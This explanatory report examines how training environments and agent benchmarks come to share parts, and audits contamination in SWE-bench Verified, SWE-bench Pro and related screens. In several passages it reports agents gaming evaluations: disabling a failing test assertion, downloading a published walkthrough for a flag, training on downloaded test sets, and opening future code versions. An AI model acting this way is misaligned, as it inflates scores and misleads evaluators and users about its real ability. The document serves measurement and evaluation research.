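# Training environments that leak into agent benchmarks, and how lineage tracking can prevent it

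## How training and testing come to share parts

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It takes actions such as running commands, editing files, querying a database or clicking through a website, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. Developers train agents on automatically scored tasks and measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of such tasks. Training and testing need the same machinery, and developers often build both from the same parts. A higher benchmark score may then mean that the agent has become more capable, or only that its training matched the test. Train-evaluation contamination means that part of an evaluation, or something closely related to it, was used to train the model being tested.

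The concern with older question-and-answer benchmarks was that test questions had appeared in the training text. An agent benchmark has many more parts than a question and an answer, and each part can overlap with the training material.

### The training loop and the test loop

In reinforcement learning, a developer sets a task, the model attempts it, and an automatic check gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This cycle repeats over many tasks.

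The environment is everything an agent acts in during one attempt: the task, the starting state, the tools, any simulated user, and the check at the end, called the verifier. The verifier may be a unit test, a checking program, a database comparison or another language model. A language model used as a verifier is called a grader here, and it often scores against a written list of criteria (a rubric). Usage varies, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, applies "grader" to any scoring logic, including plain code. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its actions. The guide also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

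*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a concrete training loop. The team works at Surge AI, which sells training data and environments, and built a fictional online shop for computer parts with over 2,500 records and 23 tools. The model being trained, GLM 4.6, acts as a customer-support agent. It attempts each task 16 times, each time in a separate copy of the shop, so that a refund in one attempt does not affect the others. A language-model judge compares the final response with the task's rubric, and the reward is the share of criteria that the response meets. The training algorithm compares the 16 attempts and adjusts the model's weights to favour the better ones. If all 16 earn the same reward, the algorithm has no basis for adjusting the weights.

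An evaluation follows the same steps as training but doesn't update the model's weights. Mehta and colleagues randomly split their tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing, and counted a test task as passed only if the agent met every criterion. After the agent trained once on each training task, its pass rate on the test tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

*CoTrace* (2026), a paper on training agents that work at a command line, contains a compact notation for this. A task x is a triple (q, s, v): an instruction, a starting state and a verifier. A model with weights θ, running in a harness H, produces a record of actions τ, and its expected performance is

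J(θ, H) = E[v(τ)],

the average verdict of the verifier over tasks and attempts. Training searches for weights that raise J. Evaluation holds the weights fixed and estimates J on a set of test tasks. Nothing in the expression obliges anyone to use a different harness, a different kind of starting state or a different verifier for the two jobs. Usually only the list of tasks changes, and sometimes not even that.

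Some engineers treat the reuse as a design goal. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that creates and runs isolated environments. Its developers want the same service to collect example attempts, run reinforcement learning and carry out evaluations, and they have good reasons, namely cost and reproducibility. Sharing a service does not by itself harm a measurement, and any harm depends on what else training and testing share.

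### How laboratories use environments

Much of this trade is private, so interviews are among the better sources on it. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier laboratories and younger AI companies. They report that laboratories use environments to train models by reinforcement learning, to benchmark them, or to collect successful attempts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate those attempts. Fine-tuning needs only one good attempt per task, and one founder said that laboratories that trail the frontier tend to favour it because large reinforcement-learning pipelines are hard to build.

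An employee of one start-up estimated that the firm gets perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for reinforcement learning training environments as for benchmarking. This is only one person's impression of one firm's requests, but if it is even roughly right, the people who build test environments for sale spend most of their time building training environments. They presumably bring the same habits and templates to both.

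Prices also encourage reuse. Interviewees mostly put a single task at $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product as complex as Slack. Exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive sale, so a vendor has reason to sell one environment to several laboratories. Barber and Denain also note that the company Prime Intellect offers bounties for training environments, some of them based on prominent benchmarks. Vendors often cannot see how customers use an environment after delivery, so they cannot vouch that it stayed out of training. One founder thought it would be hard to say how much customers used an environment for reinforcement learning and how much for generating example attempts.

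### What a shared part does to a score

Any score contains error. Write it as S = A + e, where A is the ability that the evaluator wants to know about and e is everything else that moves the number, such as a lax unit test or a grader's preference for long answers. Training changes the score by

ΔS = ΔA + Δe.

An evaluation has measurement independence when its errors are unrelated to what training rewarded, so further training gives no reason to expect e to grow. It need not be accurate. A test that scores every model five points too high still measures improvement correctly, as long as that error stays constant.

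Independence fails when a training environment and a benchmark share a weakness. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, searched its logs of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed a task by disabling the failing assertion instead of fixing the bug. A training environment with equally lax tests would repeatedly reward that trick. The benchmark would then reward it too, and Δe would be positive. If the training tests were strict, the benchmark would still accept the trick, but training would not have encouraged the model to use it.

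A reported gain can include a part that carries over to new situations and a part that depends on what training and test share. To separate the two, an evaluator replaces the shared element with a new equivalent and tests again, and the gain that remains is the part that carries over.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built a small statistical model in which the two parts are known exactly. Their subject is whether AI agents take shortcuts when asked to build predictors from tables of numbers, but the construction fits the present problem well. Each row of a table belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the quantity to predict is

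y = βᵀx + b + noise.

A predictor can learn the term βᵀx from the row's features x. The offset b belongs to the entity and is unrelated to the features, so a predictor can learn it only from other rows for the same entity. The entities in the public test also appear in the training table, so a predictor that averages an entity's past values can pick up the offset and reduce its expected squared error almost to the variance of the noise. A predictor that learns only βᵀx has an expected squared error equal to the variance of b plus the variance of the noise. The first predictor's advantage, about the variance of b, disappears on a hidden test with new entities.

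Judges labelled some runs as exploiting the shortcut in this task and in a similar one built on near-duplicate rows. Across both tasks, those runs did worse on the hidden test by a median of 1.005 in root-mean-square error, compared with 0.012 for the other runs. The judges saw the hidden scores when they assigned the labels, so the difference shows little more than that the labels are consistent.

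Real environments seldom allow such a clean split. Mehta and colleagues measured their 11.39-point gain on a test that used the same shop, tools and rubric style as training. Some of what the model learned clearly carried over, because it also improved on outside benchmarks, by 2.0 and 4.5 points on two sets of function-calling problems, 7.4 on a retail customer-service test and 6.8 on long tasks across 32 software applications. Subtracting these gains from 11.39 would not show how much of the improvement was tied to the training environment, because the scales do not match. The model already scored about 91% on function calling, for example, so it could gain at most nine points there. Testing it on a second fictional company of equal difficulty, with different tools and a different judge, would measure the tied part, but the paper has no such comparison. All of these figures also come from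 the firm that made the environment.

### Six parts that can overlap

Prasad and colleagues classify leakage by how test information reaches a predictor, which can be through rows with a common origin, near-duplicates, or repeated queries to the evaluator. A list for agents needs more routes, because agents have tools and environments as well as data. Two other papers provide examples. *PostTrainBench* (2026) asks agents to tune a base model for a given benchmark, and its audit raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. *DCAS* (2026) moves fine-tuned coding models from one harness to another.

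| Part in common | What training can fit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The solutions to particular test tasks | Agents in *PostTrainBench* downloaded the test set and trained on it |
| Source material | The code or documents behind the test tasks | Peng and colleagues derived training tasks for an office assistant partly from seeds of the benchmark Claw-Eval, then tested on Claw-Eval |
| Simulated world | The records, tools and rules of one invented place | Mehta and colleagues trained and tested in the same computer-parts shop |
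| Harness | Prompt layout, tool names, stopping rules | A coding model in *DCAS* scored 49.7% in one harness and 20.4% in another, unfamiliar one |
| Checking program | The exact conditions in the code, gaps included | A hypothetical case: one word-counting script sets the reward and later the score |
| Grader | One scoring model's preferences, or the wording of its rubric | An agent in *PostTrainBench* read a health benchmark's rubric criteria and wrote training data to match |

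The overlaps in the upper rows are the easiest to understand and control. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that keeps its test data from developers. This protects the answers, but it would not prevent a developer from using the same harness or grader in training. A grader's errors can then affect both the training reward and the benchmark score, even if no test questions leak.

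The harness is the least obvious shared part, and the evidence conflicts on whether models come to depend on the one they trained in. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that training in one fixed harness can make a model depend on how that harness orders past messages or when it prompts the model to reflect. Every fine-tuned model in *DCAS* got worse in at least one harness it had not trained on. Even a model trained on several formats scored 50.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, but 15.6% in a minimal one called mini-swe-agent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), however, reports robust results when only the harness changes, and credits varied training data. The KAT-Coder report may explain part of the disagreement, since it holds that the number of harnesses matters less than whether they differ in useful ways, such as how they shorten a long history.

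A gain tied to a harness can also be real. *CoTrace* deliberately matches training attempts to the harness the model will run in, and one 9-billion-parameter model went from 78 to 88 solved tasks out of 102 as harness and model improved in turn. A customer who runs the model in that harness gets the whole benefit, so the score misleads only if someone attributes it to the model alone.

### Leakage during the test

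An agent can also find an answer during the test, even if its training was uncontaminated. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, an overview of the CAISI findings, Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination, meaning that the model finds information that improperly reveals the solution. They distinguish it from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring. CAISI states that solution contamination is distinct from training data contamination and can occur even when a benchmark is newer than the model.

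Hamin and Edelman draw their examples from ordinary evaluation logs. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must recover a secret string, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for the string and submitted what it found. Agents can also find solutions without an internet connection. In another case, they found one for Cybench in a configuration file that someone had left where they could read it. Hamin and Edelman estimate that agents used such solutions successfully in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs.

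Agents built for web research are more exposed. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a 2025 study from the data company Scale AI, Han, Mankikar and colleagues coined "search-time contamination" for cases in which an agent retrieves a source that contains clues to the answer because it derives from the test set. They ran three Perplexity research agents on public question sets and logged every page retrieved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the agents reached copies of the dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face for about 3.4% of questions. When the team blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by approximately 15%. If that means percentage points, the full score would change by about half a point, which is small but not negligible when leading models have similar scores.

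A follow-up paper, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found more contamination. It separates search results that only point to a benchmark from pages that contain the question and pages that contain both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older medical benchmark, the agent could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The paper's main estimate, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, is less reliable. It comes from biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and the detector found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions used. The method also compares different groups of questions and assumes they are equally hard. Han and colleagues used a stronger design, rerunning the same questions with the source blocked.

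When an answer leaks during testing, an evaluator can block the website, clean the sandbox and run the same model again, and the transcript usually shows where the answer came from. When the leak happened during training, no filter at test time can remove what the model learned, and the transcript may look like quick, competent work. The evidence is then in the training records, if anyone kept them. Lineage graphs would preserve that evidence by linking each dataset or model to its sources.

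Sometimes one fault causes both problems. A researcher told Barber and Denain that models in training may cheat by opening future versions of the code they are supposed to repair. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 look at future versions during SWE-bench Verified, though never at the reference fix. If a training environment also gives models access to future versions, reinforcement learning will strengthen the habit of looking for them. Blocking access only in the benchmark then removes the leaked answers but leaves the habit in the weights.

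## SWE-bench Verified: test problems and answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. After OpenAI released it in August 2024, it became the standard measure of how well AI agents repair code. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too. Leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, and many of the problems that models still failed had faulty tests.

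### Where the problems come from

The problems come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Someone reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that usually includes both the fix and tests for it. The original SWE-bench contains 2,294 such cases from 12 public Python projects, including the web framework Django and the astronomy library Astropy.

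The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It does not see the tests or the developer's original fix, which is called the gold patch and serves as the reference solution. After the agent edits the code, the harness runs the tests. Some of them fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others are regression tests, which check that everything else still works. The agent passes only if every test passes.

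According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tests in the original SWE-bench sometimes rejected correct fixes, and many issues were too vague to have one right answer. For the Verified version, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Some errors remained after the review. The research group Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed", and *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the benchmark, includes an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems are faulty.

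The harness hides the tests and gold patches from the agent, but both have been on GitHub since the developers accepted the fix. A model can learn them without training on the benchmark's own files. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that training sets for code models usually contain recent copies of popular projects, and a recent copy includes every earlier fix that nobody has since removed. The paper examines six bug-fixing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. More than 85% of the source projects appear in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code, and more than half of the fixes were still present in the projects' code. Most of the fixes in the leaderboards studied date from before 2023, while nearly all leading models have training data from 2024 or later.

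An agent with web access can also look up the answer. In August 2026, Yang, Qin and colleagues ran 40 searches for 20 of the problems, and seven led directly to the solution (*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, 2026). Epoch prevents this by blocking network access and deleting the project history that follows the issue.

### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the problems. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any faults they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

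In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular implementation. For example, one problem from the code checker Pylint involves adding support for type hints in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description left out. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

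OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django problem, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and guessed that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django added it in 4.1. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's release notes. That information is useful to someone programming in Django today, but the problem is set before the parameter existed, so the release notes gave away part of the answer.

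To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 received each problem's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details it had not supplied. It could change the instructions or the question, or write the opening words of the tested model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, problem-specific information had appeared, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked every strong case to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff manually reviewed the strong cases that they published.

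The three published examples differ in how much they prove:

| Model | What GPT-5 supplied | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The identifier of a Django problem and part of its title, which says that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing | The right file and method, and the exact two lines that the fix added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The identifier of an Astropy problem and its topic, the removal of an automatic conversion | The file, the method, a comment word for word and the four lines of code below it |
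| Gemini 3 Flash | Only the identifier of a Django problem | The content of the issue, the old and new search patterns and the line numbers of the change |

The Gemini example is the strongest because the model could not have worked out the fix from the identifier. The Opus example is weaker than it looks because the lines Opus quoted were in Astropy's public code until the fix deleted them. Opus had clearly memorised the file, but the prompt already included the information that the fix removed the conversion.

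OpenAI concluded from these results that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. The evidence supports that claim, but OpenAI does not state in the post how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce. A prober that knows the answer and has 15 attempts is also good at finding traces of memorization that might never appear in an ordinary test run.

### How a faulty test rewards memory

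Having memorized the fix helps a model on any problem, but it helps most when the tests require something the issue doesn't mention, because a model that hasn't memorized the fix can write a correct one and still fail.

Let *f* be the share of problems whose tests demand an unstated detail. Let *a* be the chance that a model solves a sound problem by its own work, *g* the chance that it guesses the missing detail on a faulty one, and *r* the chance that it remembers the fix. If remembering the fix always leads to a pass, memory adds

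r[(1 − f)(1 − a) + f(1 − g)]

to the expected score. As models get better at programming, *a* approaches 1 and the first term in the brackets shrinks, since a model gains little from remembering answers that it could work out. The second term hardly changes, because skill seldom reveals a function name that nobody has mentioned.

OpenAI's audit found that 75 problems, or 15% of the benchmark, had tests that were too narrow or too wide. Suppose a strong model solves 95% of the sound problems and, on the faulty ones, guesses the missing detail 5% of the time. About three-quarters of the additional problems it could solve by memorizing answers would then be faulty ones. Both percentages are only illustrative, but the example shows why contamination can matter more for the ranking of strong models, even though they depend on it less for ordinary problems.

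The audit also implies a rough ceiling on scores. If all the problems outside the 82 are sound, an agent that solved all of those and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains would soon have had to come from problems that an agent could pass only with luck or prior knowledge. GPT-5.2's 31 unlikely successes account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, so memory of those problems could have added at most that much. OpenAI also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it published no figures for this.

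### How much do models remember?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how common recall is across the whole benchmark. Human experts divided each issue into pieces and ordered them from general to specific. A model first saw only the identifier and a few of the pieces, without the code, patch or tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer against the hidden solution, looking for correct details that had not yet appeared in the prompt. They then either revealed more pieces or asked for more concrete details. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the problems and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

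The 65% figure includes cases in which a model named only the right file or function. A model that knows Django well may be able to infer where Django checks usernames, and Chen and colleagues describe no comparison with similar bugs from outside the benchmark. A patch or a test is harder to infer, although a capable model can sometimes work out a short fix from a detailed description.

According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Liang and colleagues made such a comparison in 2025 and found that models could name the file to be changed for up to 76% of the benchmark's problems, compared with up to 53% for outside projects. Other differences may explain part of the gap, since the outside projects may be less famous and engineers had chosen the benchmark's issues for being clear.

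Yang and colleagues repeated the test with closer controls. They paired each benchmark problem with another bug fix from the same project, of similar size and from about the same time. Some issues name the file that needs changing, which makes memory unnecessary. These made up 31.7% of the benchmark issues and 28.6% of the controls. After removing every pair in which either issue named the file, and one in which both described the same bug, they had 100 pairs. With three guesses, GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark problems and 61% of the controls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64% and 57%.

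Both gaps are in the same direction as Liang and colleagues' result, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1 runs from 3 points in favour of the controls to 23 points in favour of the benchmark. The measured gap could be too small, because the controls are also public fixes that the models may have memorised, or too large, if the benchmark's issues are clearer than the controls'. Yang and colleagues also tried to measure how often models reproduce lines of the fix, but their automatic scorer missed most of the cases that human reviewers recognised, so they drew no conclusion. They say their results do not establish that contamination has inflated scores.

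### How much does memory add to scores?

Wu and colleagues removed the problems they judged contaminated and recalculated the scores on the public leaderboard. They counted a problem as contaminated if its project was in the model's training data and its fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. They found that every closed model had trained on every project, so for those models contamination depended only on the second condition. Removing the contaminated problems left 174 of the 500 for the Claude 4 models.

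The ten best entries as of October 2025 scored 5.2% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, on the reduced benchmark than on the full one. The largest drop was from 70.4% to 62.1%, for Claude Sonnet 4 in the harness OpenHands. Part of the drop occurred because the remaining problems are harder. Problems that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark and 14% of the reduced one. If OpenHands had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, its score would still have fallen to about 67%. Contamination or other differences between the problems could explain the remaining drop of roughly 5 percentage points.

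Wu and colleagues put more weight on the one-to-four-hour problems, where all ten entries lost at least 20% of their original success rate. But only 21 to 25 of these problems remained. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 solved 6 of 25, compared with about 8 expected from its original rate, so the result depends on roughly two problems per entry. The method could also understate the effect. A project may have rewritten a fix before the cutoff, but the model may still have learned it from an older copy, in which case some of the supposedly clean problems would be contaminated.

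Chen and colleagues kept the problems but changed how the code looked. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote some code near the bug without changing its behavior. For example, Django's well-known `QuerySet` class might become `LedgerSuite`. They ran the official tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that its behavior, including the bug, was unchanged. An agent that understands code should be able to solve the disguised version too, though it may take longer to navigate the project.

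| Model | Original | Disguised | Change in number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | +62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | +76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | +116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the 300 problems with the strongest leakage evidence | 56.7% | 42.3% | +81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, on 110 problems newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | +8% |

Chen and colleagues tested the changes separately on three models. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change in all three, and rewording the issue alone made no difference to the two GPT models. The models therefore seem to rely more on familiarity with the project than on memory of the benchmark's wording. This familiarity is partly a real ability, since a model that knows Django well will also be useful to people who work on Django. But the score is misleading if used to predict performance on a company's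 private code, which the model has never seen.

Bad names could also make any code harder to understand, so the 110 newer problems test for this. GPT-5.4-mini solved about 19 of them in either form, which supports Chen and colleagues' explanation, but this result comes from few problems and one model. If the disguise had reduced successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer problems. The number of actions is probably better evidence that familiarity matters, since the disguise increased it by 8% on the newer problems, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

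Both studies suggest an inflation of several points, but neither isolates the effect of having seen the fix. Wu and colleagues also found that the effect has declined, from 42.5% of the original score for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for those released in 2025. This need not mean that newer models remember less, since they may simply need to recall code less often to pass. *E2E-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents build a whole program from a specification, with a public project as the reference for each task. It also measures the share of 12-token sequences in an agent's code that occur in the reference. This share exceeded 50% on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, 25 for Claude Opus 5, two for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for eight other models. Standard phrases that any programmer would write therefore cannot explain most of the overlap. Some of the most capable recent models evidently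 recall a great deal of public code.

### How developers screen for memorised answers

Some developers compare an agent's solutions with the gold patches and treat close copies as signs of memory. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, did this for a benchmark that Scale AI built from 18 public projects. Experts wrote new problem statements, but the reference solutions to the 70 refactoring tasks, which ask an agent to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, come from real pull requests. For each successful attempt, they took the set of lines that the agent added, A, and the set that the gold patch added, B, and calculated the Jaccard similarity

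J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that ask the agent to write tests, four combinations of model and harness scored between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues found no clear evidence of memorisation.

They underestimate the overlap in the refactoring figures when they say that agents share a third to a half of their lines with the gold patch. Two patches of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their lines, which gives about 52% for GPT-5.4 and 68% for Opus 4.6. High overlap doesn't necessarily mean copying, since refactoring often moves existing code. But the screen has no baseline for how similar two independent solutions would be, and an average can hide a few copied patches among many original ones.

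A similarity screen also misses the memorization that matters most when tests are faulty. An agent that remembers only the name `edit_only` can write the rest of the solution itself, and its patch may look nothing like the original. Low similarity is therefore good evidence that the agent didn't copy the original patch, but much weaker evidence that its training data contained no benchmark problems or answers.

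*Benchmark Contamination*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks), describes how Anthropic screens its own results for memorisation. A Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the model under test had memorised the gold patch. It counts copied code and distinctive comments as evidence, and discounts overlap that any competent programmer would produce. This discount addresses the missing baseline, although it relies on another model from the same developer.

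Accounts differ on whether Anthropic excluded the problems flagged by its screens from Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores. Raghavendra and colleagues write that it did. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* says that the headline score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro still included them and that Anthropic did not publish a list of them. The post quotes the announcement's footnote, where Anthropic claims only that Opus 4.7 keeps its lead over Opus 4.6 when the flagged problems are left out. That wording fits the post's account better.

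If Opus 4.7 still leads its predecessor after the flagged problems are excluded, it is probably the better model. But the exclusion does not establish what Opus 4.7 would score without memorised problems, and it cannot support a comparison with GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6% on the full set. That comparison would require screening both models in the same way and removing every problem flagged for either model from both scores.

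### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, drawn from both public and private projects, and its public part contains 731 problems. Many of the public projects use licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. The benchmark's makers hoped these licences would discourage AI companies from training on the projects. OpenAI ran its contamination probe on SWE-bench Pro and found some cases, but they were rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word.

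A licence does not stop other people from copying code. *AgentSeal*, an audit by the makers of the tool of the same name, searched outside the original projects and found text from the gold patches of 234 of the 731 problems. For 148 problems, the hidden tests were visible in the original pull request. The makers could not date the copies, so some may have appeared only after the benchmark did. They stress that public availability does not prove that any model trained on the material.

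Scores on the public problems then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark as well and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents with access to the code then investigated these problems, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged problem. The researcher and the agents judged 200 problems broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) dates the withdrawal to July 2026.

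OpenAI retracted the recommendation because of broken problems and did not claim to have found more contamination. Some tests passed only particular implementations, and some prompts left out or contradicted what the tests required. Other tests were lax enough to pass incomplete fixes. Lax tests raise scores and the other faults usually lower them, so the audit does not show whether the benchmark overstates or understates ability overall.

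The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in problems that make up 9.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all of these and every sound problem, but failed all the others, would score about 75%, which is 5 points below the best result of 80.3%. So either the best model passed several dozen problems that the engineers considered unfair or misleading, or some of those problems are fairer than the engineers thought. A model could pass such problems by correctly guessing what the tests required, or from memory. OpenAI did not try to distinguish guessing from memory in its second audit.

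OpenAI traces much of the trouble to the way both benchmarks reuse pull requests. Developers write a pull request's tests to check one particular change, not to recognise every valid solution. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced programmers write for the purpose. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), for example, has expert-written tasks in unfamiliar codebases and graders that follow the specification. Other groups collect only tasks newer than a model's training data. Both approaches keep the answers out of the training data at first, but the protection lasts only as long as model developers exclude the tasks and solutions from later training.

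## Screening training environments against coding and terminal benchmarks

Keeping a benchmark out of later training is hard because training sets for coding agents are often built from the same public projects and by the same method as the benchmarks. Developers therefore run overlap screens, which compare training material with evaluation material and flag matches. Some screens flag only identical files, while others flag any training task that comes from the same project as an evaluation task.

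### How one pipeline produces training and test tasks

SWE-bench required manual setup of each project's software, which limits how many projects a benchmark can cover. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated that step. The team, at the cloud company Nebius, started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories, which hold projects' code and its history. They kept pull requests that resolved a single issue, changed between one and 15 files, and added or modified tests, which left about 153,400 candidates.

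A language model then read each project's installation notes and wrote a recipe for setting it up. The recipe worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The pipeline next ran the tests with and without the developer's fix. It kept a candidate if at least one test failed without the fix, all the failing tests passed with it, and the fix broke no test that had passed before. This left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, which the team recommends for reinforcement learning.

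The same pipeline also produced a benchmark of 294 tasks from 169 repositories. The benchmark is part of the same data release, so anyone who trains on the whole release and then reports a benchmark score has trained on the test tasks.

For other models, the leaderboard from Badertdinov and colleagues marks a result as potentially contaminated if it includes issues created before the model's release. This date check works even for closed models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. But an issue from April 2025 counts as fresh for a model released in March 2025, even if that model trained on fifty earlier issues from the same project.

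DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated the score on the older benchmark. The new tasks may also be harder or lower in quality, and the team acknowledges that its automatic pipeline lets through some tasks that nobody could solve from the issue alone.

### From file hashes to shared repositories

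Screens differ mainly in the unit they compare. The table runs from the narrowest unit to the broadest.

| Unit compared | What the screen flags | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Exact copies of a file | The same data saved with one column removed |
| Task identifiers | Tasks with the same name on both sides | The same task under another naming scheme |
| Word sequences | Passages copied word for word | Paraphrases and translations |
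| Similarity scores | Texts that share many short phrases | The same task described in different words |
| Repositories | Any two tasks from the same project | Renamed copies of a project, and similar bugs elsewhere |

In *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether 1,686 environments, in which an agent tests a hypothesis on real scientific data, shared files with three data-analysis benchmarks. They compared the files' hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if a single character changes. The 2,461 training files, of which 991 were distinct, matched none of the 165 files in DiscoveryBench, the seven in DABStep or the 548 in DataSciBench. A separate comparison of source dataset names also found no matches.

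The hash result of 0 matches out of 720 is weaker evidence against reuse than it appears, because the software that imports each dataset keeps only the variables needed for analysis. It leaves business names and review text out of the Yelp business data, for example, so a benchmark file made from the same data would probably have a different hash. Comparing source names helps, but the same dataset may have different names in two archives. Xu and colleagues claim only that they found no reuse of exact files or source names, and they expect the topics to be broadly similar.

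Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, ran into the naming problem with coding tasks. They used reinforcement learning to train small coding models on tasks from three public collections: R2E-Gym, Scale-SWE and the second version of SWE-rebench. Their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 47.4% to 65.0% on 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They screened three sets of training tasks against that benchmark:

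- a curated set of 7,500 tasks whose issue, tests and gold patch agreed with one another
- a control set of 7,500, mostly tasks that the curation had rejected
- a set of 4,889 tasks, used for two training runs that differed only in their tests.

No task identifier in any of the three sets matched one in the benchmark, but Liu and colleagues call this weak evidence. R2E-Gym identifiers combine the project's name with a code for one version of it, as in `pillow@5908ccc5`. Scale-SWE identifiers look like `adamchainz_flake8-no-pep420_pr103`. The benchmark's only Flask problem is called `pallets__flask-5014`. If R2E-Gym contained the same problem, its identifier there would begin with `flask@`, and a search for identical names would miss it.

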